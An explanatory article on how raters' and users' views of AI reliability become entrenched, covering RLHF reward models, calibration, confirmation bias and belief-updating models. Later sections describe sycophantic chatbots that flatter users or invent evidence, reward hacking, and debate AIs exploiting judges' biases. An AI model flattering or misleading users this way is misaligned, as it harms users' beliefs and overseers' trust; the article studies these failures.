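# Correcting Entrenched Human Feedback and User Trust in AI Outputs

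## Raters, users and what it means for a view of an AI to become fixed

Before releasing a conversational AI system, developers pay people to compare its answers and use those choices to shape how it behaves. After release, users decide how far to believe each answer. Both groups form opinions about how good the answers are, and those opinions affect how they read later ones. Psychologists have studied slow and one-sided changes of opinion since the 1960s. Research on whether people's opinions of AI change in the same way, and on what helps people correct a mistaken view, is much newer.

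A rater is someone a developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs for training or evaluating a model. A user relies on an AI system for their own purposes. The roles overlap a little, since a user who taps a thumbs-up under an answer is also rating it.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Developers usually use human opinion to shape an AI's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. The developer then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

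The link between choices and scores is normally a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common choice. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. The formula has no term for whether a rater was tired, misinformed or convinced in advance. If most raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the confident wrong answer gets the higher score.

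Developers use a reward model to stand in for human raters because human raters are expensive. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, covers forms of feedback other than rankings, including star ratings, corrections and written comments. Rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, but they carry less information than comments because they don't record why a rater preferred one answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the sequence of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and tuning as the standard method, alongside newer methods that skip the reward model and tune directly on raters' comparisons.

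How long a rater's choice keeps affecting the model depends on how the developer gathers data. In online RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons as the model changes. In offline RLHF, the developer uses a dataset that raters completed earlier, so the model learns from the judgments they made at the time.

### From a user's trust to reliance, and back into training

Trust is a belief about how likely an AI system is to be right, or to perform as intended, while reliance is acting on its output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They also warn that questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on the right answers. To measure reliance, experimenters have to observe what people do with each piece of advice.

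Usually, though, more trust brings more reliance, and some of what users do reaches the developer as feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, researchers at Meta trained a model to predict the chance that a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji, then tuned an assistant to raise that chance. In live tests, the share of these "Love" reactions rose by 28%. The researchers argue, fairly, that raters follow written guidelines and may not care about what ordinary users care about. But users follow no guidelines, few of them react, and some react in bad faith. The researchers also ran into reward hacking, where a model earns the reward in ways its designers did not want.

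### Three things that can become fixed

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant whether the city museum is open on Mondays. It says yes and gives the hours. She has used the assistant for months and it is usually right, so she taps the thumbs-up and plans her trip.

Nadia now believes one answer, that the museum opens on Mondays. That evening she reads a forum post saying it is closed on Mondays, and she assumes the post is out of date. This is a small example of how a belief can lead someone to dismiss evidence against it. On Monday she finds the door locked and immediately drops the belief.

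She also believes the system gets this sort of thing right about nine times in ten. The locked door is evidence about that too, but it is only one case among many. She might lower her estimate slightly, keep it the same and blame the museum, or decide never to ask the assistant about opening hours again.

What happened at the museum door doesn't change Nadia's thumbs-up, which is still in the developer's records as approval of a wrong answer. Unless she goes back to the conversation or someone at the company checks the answer, the developer may train a model on that label months after she stopped believing the answer. The same is true for a paid rater who preferred the wrong answer in a comparison and found the mistake on the museum's website a week later.

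So correcting one of the three can leave the other two unchanged. Showing Nadia that the answer was wrong fixes her plans for next Monday, but it may do little to change her general trust and doesn't change the label.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they, or the AI they trust, are right. If Nadia is 90% sure of each answer and nine in ten are correct, she is well calibrated. A person who trusts an AI too much or too little is miscalibrated.

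Discrimination, the skill of accepting correct outputs more often than incorrect ones, is separate from calibration. A user who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 90% of the time may be perfectly calibrated about it but has no discrimination, because she also accepts the 10% that is wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe such a user as merely complying with the system. They reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and the same person can do both.

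The most common single measure of how good a person's probabilities are is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take the probability a person gave, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all the answers. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Take ten answers, six of them right:

- Saying 90% every time: (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33
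- Saying 60% every time: (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24

The second person is exactly calibrated and scores better, but 0.24 is barely better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50% to everything. To do much better, a person has to discriminate between right and wrong answers. Somebody who gave 90% to the six right answers and 10% to the four wrong ones would score 0.01. An improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better discrimination or both, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

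### When a firm view is an error

A belief can be sound even if new evidence hardly changes it. Suppose Nadia had checked a hundred of the assistant's answers before its wrong answer about the museum, and ninety were correct. She now has ninety correct out of 101, so her estimate of its accuracy should fall from 90% to 89%. If she had checked only ten answers and found nine correct, the same error should lower her estimate from 90% to 82%. It would be wrong to call her stubborn for barely changing her mind in the first case. Formal updating rules make this exact by counting a starting belief as a number of imagined past observations. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this approach to describe how an ideal reasoner would learn about an AI.

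A view is entrenched when it moves less than the available evidence warrants, and the main difficulty is judging how much the evidence warrants. Answers that Nadia read but never checked should not count among her hundred, though she may well feel that they do. A long record in one task also supports only a weak opinion about another, since, as Biswas and colleagues stress, the same system may be good at grammar and poor at planning trips. Developers also replace their models, so a user who formed a view of last year's version, good or bad, from plenty of careful evidence may have very little evidence about this year's.

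### Where the psychological concepts come from

In this literature, conservatism means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, compared people's estimates with the formula in three experiments and found that the estimates usually shifted too little. Giving people more data did not fix this, though the shortfall was smaller when each piece of evidence was weak. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

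Why people fall short is less settled. Edwards thought that they understand each piece of evidence well enough but combine the pieces badly. Others suspected that people misjudge how strong each piece is, or that they avoid writing down extreme numbers. The last idea fits a result from the 1966 experiments, in which estimates came closest to Bayes' rule when people answered in odds on a logarithmic scale, where large numbers look less extreme. If people do avoid extreme numbers, some of the measured conservatism comes from how they report a belief and some from the belief itself. This problem may also affect any study that asks users to rate their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

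Conservative thinkers give too little weight to evidence of every kind, whereas confirmation bias depends on which side the evidence favours. Francis Bacon described this bias in 1620. The standard modern review, *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to what one already believes. Nickerson adds that people mostly do this without knowing it. They can do it even when they have no stake in the matter. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people had to discover the rule behind a triplet of numbers, such as 2-4-6, by proposing triplets of their own. Those who guessed "successive even numbers" kept proposing successive even numbers, got a yes every time, and never learned that the real rule was broader. A user who tests an assistant only on questions it handles well can likewise fail to discover its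 faults.

Another experiment in Nickerson's review is closer to the question of trust. In 1975, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told some that they were far above average and others that they were far below, regardless of their answers. The researchers then explained that the feedback was arbitrary. People who had heard good news still rated themselves as better at the task than those who had heard bad news, so much of their belief remained after the evidence for it was gone. Nickerson also notes that the bias affects true beliefs, and can leave a person far surer of a correct view than the evidence justifies.

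Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on later judgements. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1974. A related bias, the primacy effect, gives extra weight to early evidence. Nickerson describes a 1967 study in which people watched sixty draws of coloured chips and had to say which of two urns the chips came from. The first thirty draws favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, so the evidence was even overall, but people still leaned towards the urn favoured by the early draws. In the same way, the first few answers a user gets from an AI, or the first answer a rater reads, may count for more than they should.

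Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without giving contrary information due weight. The term comes from research on cockpits and control rooms, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 work by Skitka and colleagues as an early demonstration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between missing problems that the system fails to flag and following its incorrect advice. It reports that the bias also occurs with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

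In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's habit of preferring a human forecaster to a more accurate statistical one. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make fifteen predictions and saw the true result each time, some made their own predictions and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a cash bonus. The model was more accurate in all five studies, yet people who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate this with drivers, who think little of picking a slow route themselves but stop trusting a GPS that picks the same one.

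A belief that changes too fast, as this one does, can still become entrenched, because a person who drops a tool stops collecting evidence about it. Too much trust can persist for a similar reason, since a person who never checks the output doesn't see the errors. The 2015 design may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten paid rounds, so a modest loss of confidence could change their choice for every round.

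### How the question entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Most alignment researchers come from machine learning, and for some years they treated the people who supply feedback as a given. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) objected that an AI taught human values by asking people questions can be no better than their answers, and that people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited patience. Such an AI might, without any intent to deceive, give wrong answers that sound right, because its only standard of truth is what people approve. They argued that only experiments on people could show how serious this problem was. When they announced the paper, OpenAI was advertising for full-time social scientists to run those experiments.

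Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. They expected debate to amplify the judge's reasoning, whether good or bad. If she can follow an argument and change her mind, the honest AI helps her reach answers she could not have found alone. But a judge with too much confirmation bias accepts misleading support for what she already thinks and dismisses the rebuttal, and an AI trained to win debates in front of her learns to exploit that. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. They called this an intuition and did not know whether most people are above the threshold.

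They had tried a few debates between human experts, and the first results were discouraging. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and so sided with the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions fixed that problem. They were hopeful because brief training in probability had improved people's forecasts for a year or more. The concern has since become a research topic. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia et al., 2025) describes the ideal judge as someone who has neutral starting beliefs and does not know which side the untrusted AI is on, though few real judges fit that description.

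By 2025, Google DeepMind's safety plans addressed rater bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) notes that RLHF trains an AI to produce what raters endorse, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. The possible biases it lists include giving extra weight to whatever comes first or last, a readiness to agree, and egocentric bias, the tendency to favour answers that match one's own opinions, which the paper links to AI flattery. It also notes that tired raters may assume longer answers are better, and that the reward model then learns this rule. The list omits confirmation bias, though egocentric bias overlaps with it and the paper says the list is incomplete.

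Raters' random errors tend to cancel out as developers collect more labels, but when most raters share a bias, more labels of the same kind only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. Shah and colleagues mention that developers can try to avoid situations where the bias is extreme, or they can model the bias and correct the labels for it. The second remedy requires somebody to have measured the bias first.

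## Mathematical models of how one person learns about an AI's reliability

To measure how biased a person's opinion is, researchers need to know what an unbiased opinion would be. For beliefs about how often an AI is right, they usually calculate this with the Beta-binomial model. The model combines a beta distribution, which describes the person's uncertainty about the AI's accuracy, with a binomial distribution, which describes how many right answers an AI of a given accuracy will produce.

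### The benchmark

The model takes two numbers from a person before she sees any answers. One is her estimate of the AI's accuracy, p. The other is her prior strength, S, meaning how many observed answers that estimate is worth to her. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, give the formula for what she should believe after c right answers and f wrong ones:

belief = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

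In other words, it adds the real answers to the S imagined ones and takes the share that were right.

Suppose Nadia, the museum visitor, starts asking her assistant about train times. She expects it to be right 80% of the time, and she holds that view about as firmly as if she had already checked ten answers, so p = 0.8 and S = 10. She then checks ten real answers and finds that five are right. Her belief should become (8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.65, which is midway between 80% and 50% because the ten imagined answers and the ten real ones count equally. If she moves only half as far as she should, she reports 0.725.

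The benchmark assumes that the AI's accuracy stays fixed and that Nadia knows whether each answer was right, but either assumption can fail. Suppose she believes an assistant is 90% accurate, with as much confidence as a hundred answers would give her, and the developer replaces it with a version that is 60% accurate. After twenty answers from the new version, twelve of them right, the formula still gives 85%. She would be much closer to the truth if she had discarded the old record. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows more generally that when a person's model of how the evidence arises is wrong, some ways of breaking Bayes' rule do better than following it.

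### Telling a firm prior from conservatism

A perfect reasoner with a firm starting belief and a half-speed reasoner with a looser one can both move from 0.8 to 0.725. For the perfect reasoner, setting S = 30 in the formula gives (24 + 5) / 40 = 0.725. A researcher who sees Nadia make this move might call her conservative, but the move alone doesn't show which kind of reasoner she is. Only the half-speed reasoner is making a mistake, at least if the firm belief rests on real experience.

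Asking about S beforehand is one way to separate them. In their earlier multi-task experiment, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. According to the formula, the gap between the two replies is 1/(S + 1). Nadia should say 82% and 73% if S = 10, and 81% and 77% if S = 30.

The method has weaknesses. Each participant did three tasks, and Biswas and colleagues could use 440 of the 720 sets of replies. For another 216 they assumed S = 10, and they repeated the analysis with S = 5 and S = 20 to see whether the choice mattered. A more serious weakness is that a conservative person may be conservative about imaginary evidence too. If the half-speed Nadia also moves half as far in her imagination, her replies imply S = 21. Her real movement then looks like 77% of what it should be, because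 the estimate of her prior includes much of her conservatism.

A longer record makes it easier to tell these two kinds of people apart. Suppose Nadia checks a hundred answers and half are right. A perfect reasoner with S = 30 should now be at 57%, while someone with S = 10 who always reports half the proper distance from her starting point is at 66%. Participants in the multi-task experiment saw ten answers per task, which is too few to distinguish the two.

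Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether someone has learned from an answer. With S = 30, one right answer should raise a belief of 80% to only 80.6%, and few people would move a slider for that. Biswas and colleagues therefore warn that a person whose report stays the same may have changed their mind slightly or may have failed to learn.

### Whether a conservative learner gets there in the end

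If Nadia always stopped halfway between her starting point and the benchmark, she would never learn the assistant's true reliability. With an assistant that is right half the time, her estimate would settle at 65%. It seems more natural to suppose that she takes half the proper step from her current estimate after each answer. Her estimate would then approach the true value, but slowly. Starting from S = 10, an ideal learner removes nine-tenths of her initial error, on average, within 90 answers, while a learner who takes half-steps needs about 1,000.

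Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, proved a more general version of this. They describe a person's belief after each observation as a mixture:

new belief = (1 − γ) × (what Bayes' rule gives) + γ × (old belief)

If γ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule. If it is positive she underreacts to evidence, and if it is negative she overreacts. They showed that someone who underreacts will eventually forecast accurately, as long as she gave the truth some probability at the start and never ignores the evidence altogether. Overreaction, however, can make a person's beliefs swing so widely that she sometimes settles permanently on something false. This is surprising because a person who overreacts seems the easiest to correct.

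The guarantee for people who underreact holds only if how much they underreact doesn't depend on the content of the new observation. It fails if Nadia is slow to accept bad news about the assistant but quick to accept good news. Epstein and colleagues give an example in which such a person is at least as likely to end up with wrong forecasts as with accurate ones. This uneven underreaction is very close to confirmation bias.

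### Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias

Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) models what happens when a person misreads evidence against her current view. To apply the model to Nadia, suppose the assistant is either good at train times and gets three in four right, or bad and gets one in four right. She starts with no opinion about which is true. Each answer she checks is a signal that points to the true possibility with probability θ, here 0.75.

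Once she leans one way, she misreads a signal against her view with probability q and counts it as support. For example, if she thinks the assistant is good, she may blame the railway for a wrong departure time and decide the answer was fine. She always reads supporting signals correctly. She doesn't know she misreads any signals, and she otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

Now suppose she thinks the assistant is good and it is actually bad. A signal in favour of her false belief arrives with probability 1 − θ. A signal against it arrives with probability θ, and she turns a share q of those into support. So the chance that she sees support for the false belief is

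(1 − θ) + qθ

Her false belief gets stronger on average when this is more than one half. Rearranging gives

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When θ = 0.75, the threshold is one third. If Nadia excuses more than a third of the assistant's wrong answers, using it more will tend to make her more confident that it is good. The same threshold applies to distrust, so a sceptic who finds fault with more than a third of a good assistant's right answers will tend to grow more sceptical.

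This doesn't mean that everyone above the threshold ends up wrong, because many people never form the false belief or get out of it early. Take q = 0.5. Nadia now sees support for a false belief 62.5% of the time. If the false belief is one signal ahead, the chance that the tally ever gets back to even is 0.375/0.625, or 60%, so 40% of the time she never recovers. When the true belief is one signal ahead, the chance of falling back to even is only one in seven. Putting these together, Rabin and Schrag find that she ends up virtually certain of the falsehood about 13% of the time, even with unlimited evidence. Better signals raise the threshold and lower that risk:

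| Chance that a signal is right (θ) | Share of contrary signals she must misread for a false belief to grow | Chance of ending up certain of the falsehood when q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 34% |
| 0.67 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 2% |

With θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the risk of permanent error is 48% if the first signal points the wrong way and 2% if it points the right way. A good assistant that happens to get its first question wrong could permanently lose a user like this.

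In the model, a person with this bias is on average too sure of whatever she believes, because she has probably misread some of the evidence against it. But someone who has just changed her mind is often not sure enough. If Nadia distrusted the assistant for months and only recently began to trust it, she was misreading its successes all that time, so its record is probably better than she thinks. Rabin and Schrag also prove that a biased person's best guess is right more often than not, though it can still be badly wrong in particular cases. With θ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, there is a 27% chance that after fifty signals an outsider who knew about her bias and saw her tally would think her best guess was more likely wrong than right.

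Rabin and Schrag support their assumption of misreading with experiments in which the same information pushed opposing groups further apart. In one, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same material on the Three Mile Island accident and on a false military alert. Among supporters, 54% became more favourable and 7% less so, while 45% of opponents became more hostile and 7% less so. Rabin and Schrag acknowledge that the evidence on this kind of polarisation is mixed. They also chose their values of q to illustrate the model, so the numbers above don't come from measurements of real people. The model keeps q constant, though they suspect it rises with the strength of the belief.

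They distinguish using prior knowledge to interpret unclear evidence from counting that interpretation as new evidence. A teacher can reasonably use what she knows of a student to interpret an unclear exam answer, but it is a mistake to then count the resulting mark as fresh evidence of the student's ability. Likewise, Nadia may be right to give a vague answer from a usually reliable assistant the benefit of the doubt, but she goes wrong if she counts it as another success.

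People seem to learn about human advisers somewhat like this. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) combined a learning model with an experiment on clients judging financial advisers. In the model, confirmation bias reinforces the effect of first impressions. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a version of the model with limited memory, in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe. A financial adviser is a fair comparison for an AI here, since clients often can't tell good advice from bad when they get it.

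### What the models imply for correction

If Nadia is merely conservative, the remedy is more evidence and some patience. If she is above Rabin and Schrag's threshold, more evidence of the same kind may never be enough and can make things worse. Rabin and Schrag conclude that an employer may do better not to encourage a biased employee to gather information, even when the information is free, because the employee will become overconfident and take bad risks.

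Two other remedies follow from the formula. One is to lower q by making the evidence harder to misread. Suppose θ is 0.75, which puts the threshold at one third, and Nadia excuses 40% of wrong answers. If seeing the official timetable beside each answer reduces that to 30%, she falls below the threshold and will eventually drop any false belief she forms. The other remedy is to raise θ by testing the assistant on questions where a good system and a bad one differ more sharply. At θ = 0.9 the threshold is 44%, so Nadia would get to the truth even if she still excused 40%.

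Weak evidence can entrench a false belief. Suppose each signal is right only 55% of the time and a person starts out 60% sure of something false. If she misreads a third of the contrary signals, there is nearly an 80% chance that she never gives the belief up. Rabin and Schrag doubt that people pay attention to signals that weak. Still, a vague sense that an answer "seemed fine" is probably weak evidence of this sort, and users get a lot of it.

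Some people may overlook contrary evidence instead of turning it into support. Rabin and Schrag expected similar results in that case. An overlooked signal adds nothing to either side, so the false belief grows only if (1 − θ) is larger than θ(1 − q). The threshold for q is therefore twice as high as when people misread the evidence. With θ = 0.75, Nadia would have to overlook more than two thirds of the wrong answers. So it matters whether a user overlooks an error or treats it as support, and researchers who record only her final level of trust can't tell which happened.

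### Early errors and late errors

In the Beta-binomial formula, only the total numbers of right and wrong answers matter. Five right answers followed by five wrong ones should leave Nadia with the same estimate of the AI's reliability as the reverse order. In Rabin and Schrag's model, the early answers matter most. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 in which the later ones often matter most.

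They suggested that people take their current belief as an anchor and adjust it for each new item. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* writes the general rule as

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

Mildly good news can count as bad if it falls below the reference point. If Nadia expects an excellent answer and gets an adequate one, her trust may fall. The model also includes a contrast effect, in which the stronger a belief is, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it (summarised in Ibrahim and Shehata, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

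Under a simple rule, each right answer closes a fifth of the gap between Nadia's belief and 100%, and each wrong answer lowers her belief by a fifth. If she starts at 80%, five right answers followed by five wrong ones bring her to 31%, while the reverse order brings her to 76%. The benchmark with S = 10 gives 65% in either order. The contrast effect also occurs in the benchmark, where a wrong answer lowers a high belief more than a low one, so it is not an error in itself. The simple rule's flaw is that it gives a new answer the same weight however long the record grows, so old answers lose their influence.

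*Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, by Qiao and Lagnado, explains that Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for short, simple tasks depends on when people give their judgement. People who answer after every item should overweight the latest ones (a recency effect), and people who answer once at the end should overweight the earliest (a primacy effect). In complex tasks, both groups should show recency. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that the order should make no difference if all the evidence points the same way.

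The prediction that people who judge after every item will give more weight to the latest ones has held up fairly well. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) had 40 students play a ship's captain and decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from two clues. After fifty rounds with feedback, the students had learned most of the true frequencies, yet the clue they saw last still swayed their ratings more. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for each side. Those who judged guilt after every piece put its chance at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. People who judged each side's evidence as a whole showed no order effect, although Hogarth and Einhorn would have expected recency there too.

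Other researchers dispute the theory behind this. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe an older argument that predicts the opposite, with primacy when people judge as they go and recency when they judge from memory. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) builds confirmation bias into a different model and gets recency over most of its range, so primacy does not necessarily follow from the bias. Recency also appears if people give too little weight to their earlier belief at each step, which is roughly the reverse of conservatism. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* found this in a task with coloured beads. Kopp (2025) points out that psychologists have traditionally studied conservatism in abstract tasks with urns, and have often studied this neglect of prior information in realistic ones. Asking an AI about trains is a realistic task, but rating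 its accuracy from 0 to 100 after each answer seems closer to the urn tasks.

The models make sharply different predictions about an AI that makes a cluster of errors. In Rabin and Schrag's model, errors in the first few uses do lasting damage to trust, while a user who already trusts the AI explains away later ones. The recency models predict that early errors fade in importance once the AI improves, and that a late run of errors can undo the trust built over months of good service. Asking for a rating after every answer may itself encourage recency, so experiments that do this could understate the harm early errors do when users aren't asked for ratings. Outside the laboratory, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021), in *First Impression Bias*, found lasting first impressions among professional stock analysts. If a firm had done especially badly in the year before an analyst began to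 follow it, the analyst's later forecasts were too pessimistic. Bad first impressions had larger and longer-lasting effects than good ones.

### When people are not paying attention

All these models assume that Nadia takes in every answer. Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2018) split learning into two steps. A person first decides whether to revise her belief, and then by how much. They paid participants according to the beliefs they reported, and found that these beliefs stayed the same for stretches, with bursts of revision in between. Participants revised partly at random and partly in response to their situation.

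How an AI's errors affect a person's trust depends on why the person doesn't always revise it. If Nadia revises at random moments but remembers the whole record, the timing of an error affects only when her trust falls. If she forgets whatever she didn't attend to, she is equally likely to miss an early error and a late one. If she revises only once enough evidence has built up, a single error has no visible effect, but several close together cause a sudden drop in her trust. The same number of errors spread among right answers might never change it.

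People can also stop paying attention without making any mistake in reasoning. Rabin and Schrag note that because checking takes effort, a sensible person may look at evidence until she is sure enough and then stop. Her trust then depends only on the errors she saw before she stopped. This works well as long as the AI stays the same. If a new version is worse at train times, Nadia will go on trusting it until she misses a train. Until then, clearer evidence would help her only if something also made her look at it.

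## Mathematical models of the loop between human approval and AI behaviour

The models of a single learner assume that the AI's answers don't depend on what Nadia thinks. She may misread them, but their accuracy doesn't change with her trust in the assistant. A sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with or flatter the user, breaks this assumption. Her current belief affects the evidence she gets next, so holding a view can make her more confident in it even if she reasons perfectly.

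### A chatbot that picks evidence to please

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, set out to explain "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave a user dangerously sure of something outlandish. The user in their model follows Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose she is Nadia, and she is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

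1. Nadia states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. The bot reports one of them. In an impartial round it picks at random and tells the truth. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever will most raise her belief in the view she has just stated, and it may invent a headline to do so.
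4. Nadia updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot was impartial.

The bot isn't designed to convince Nadia of a particular view, and it isn't told which view is true. In the simulations, vaccines are safe, and she starts out 50% sure that they are. Each real headline has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, so one headline multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure of either view, she needs to hear twelve more headlines for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became 99% sure that vaccines are unsafe.

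With an honest bot, this happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred, through an unlucky run of headlines. With a bot that is sycophantic in every round, it happens in half of them, because nothing she hears depends on the truth. Sycophancy in 10% of rounds raised the rate significantly above the honest bot's. For a bot that is sycophantic half the time, the settings imply a rate of about 30%. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues, who measured sycophancy rates of 50–70% for leading models in 2025.

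Some of this harm could come from the invented headlines alone. To check, the researchers simulated a bot that invents headlines at random, whatever Nadia has said. This bot also caused false certainty, but at every level it did so less often than the sycophantic bot.

Once Nadia is nearly sure of the falsehood, she states it almost every time. The arithmetic is then the same as in Rabin and Schrag's model of people who misread contrary evidence, although here Nadia reads everything correctly and the bias comes from the bot. If the bot is sycophantic in a share π of rounds, she hears support for the falsehood with probability 0.4 + 0.6π. This is more than half when π is above 17%, which matches the threshold in their model for signals that are right 60% of the time.

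### Truthful bots and suspicious users

Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that reports only true headlines but still picks the one Nadia will like best. False certainty was rarer than with a bot that could invent headlines, but it still rose with sycophancy. The settings imply that a bot that always flatters but never lies leaves roughly 15% of users certain of the falsehood. If Nadia says vaccines are dangerous, at least one of two true headlines will support her 64% of the time, whereas a bot that doesn't try to please her would report such a headline only 40% of the time. With five headlines to choose from, the flattering bot could find a true one that supports her 92% of the time.

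The other remedy is to warn the user. The informed Nadia knows exactly how a sycophantic bot behaves, but she has to estimate how often this one is sycophantic as well as whether vaccines are safe. If it agrees with everything she says, she learns to ignore it, and her belief that they are safe stays near 50%. She is much safer than the naive user at every level of sycophancy. Her risk is still significantly higher than with an honest bot when the bot is sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds. At these moderate levels she correctly concludes that the bot is sometimes informative, but by bad luck she sometimes ends up believing something false. Her risk falls from 60% upwards because heavy flattery is easy to notice.

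Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. The comparison is apt, but the effect is limited because an informed user of this kind is calibrated on average. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred. The researchers accept that the remaining increases can be small, but reply that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

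When the researchers combined the remedies, the informed user did worse with a sycophantic AI that selects which truths to tell than with one that makes things up. The researchers suspect selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do. So a developer who removes fabrication without reducing sycophancy may make the sycophancy harder for a careful user to detect.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

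Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a milder kind of agreement. Their chatbot takes the hypothesis the user names and gives an example that would be typical if that hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most flattering evidence. The user mistakes this for an independent example from the world.

Let d₀ be what she has seen so far and d₁ the new example. She names a hypothesis h* with probability p(h* | d₀), and the chatbot draws d₁ from p(d₁ | h*). Bayes' rule gives her new belief in any hypothesis h:

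p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ she considers. It is also the overall chance that this chatbot produces d₁. Averaging over all the examples she might get therefore cancels it, and leaves

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, then, Nadia learns nothing from the conversation. Suppose she is 60% sure of hypothesis A and 40% sure of B, and A-like examples appear 60% of the time if A is true and 40% if B is. She gets an A-like example 52% of the time, which raises her belief in A to 69%, and a B-like one 48% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. Her average belief in A is still 60%. If B is true, honest examples would have lowered it to about 58% on average.

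As the rounds go on, each person becomes nearly certain of either A or B, though the average doesn't show this. If Nadia starts out 60% confident in A, she has a 60% chance of ending up sure of A and a 40% chance of ending up sure of B, whichever is true. She also has no statistical reason to be suspicious, because the examples arrive exactly as often as her beliefs predict.

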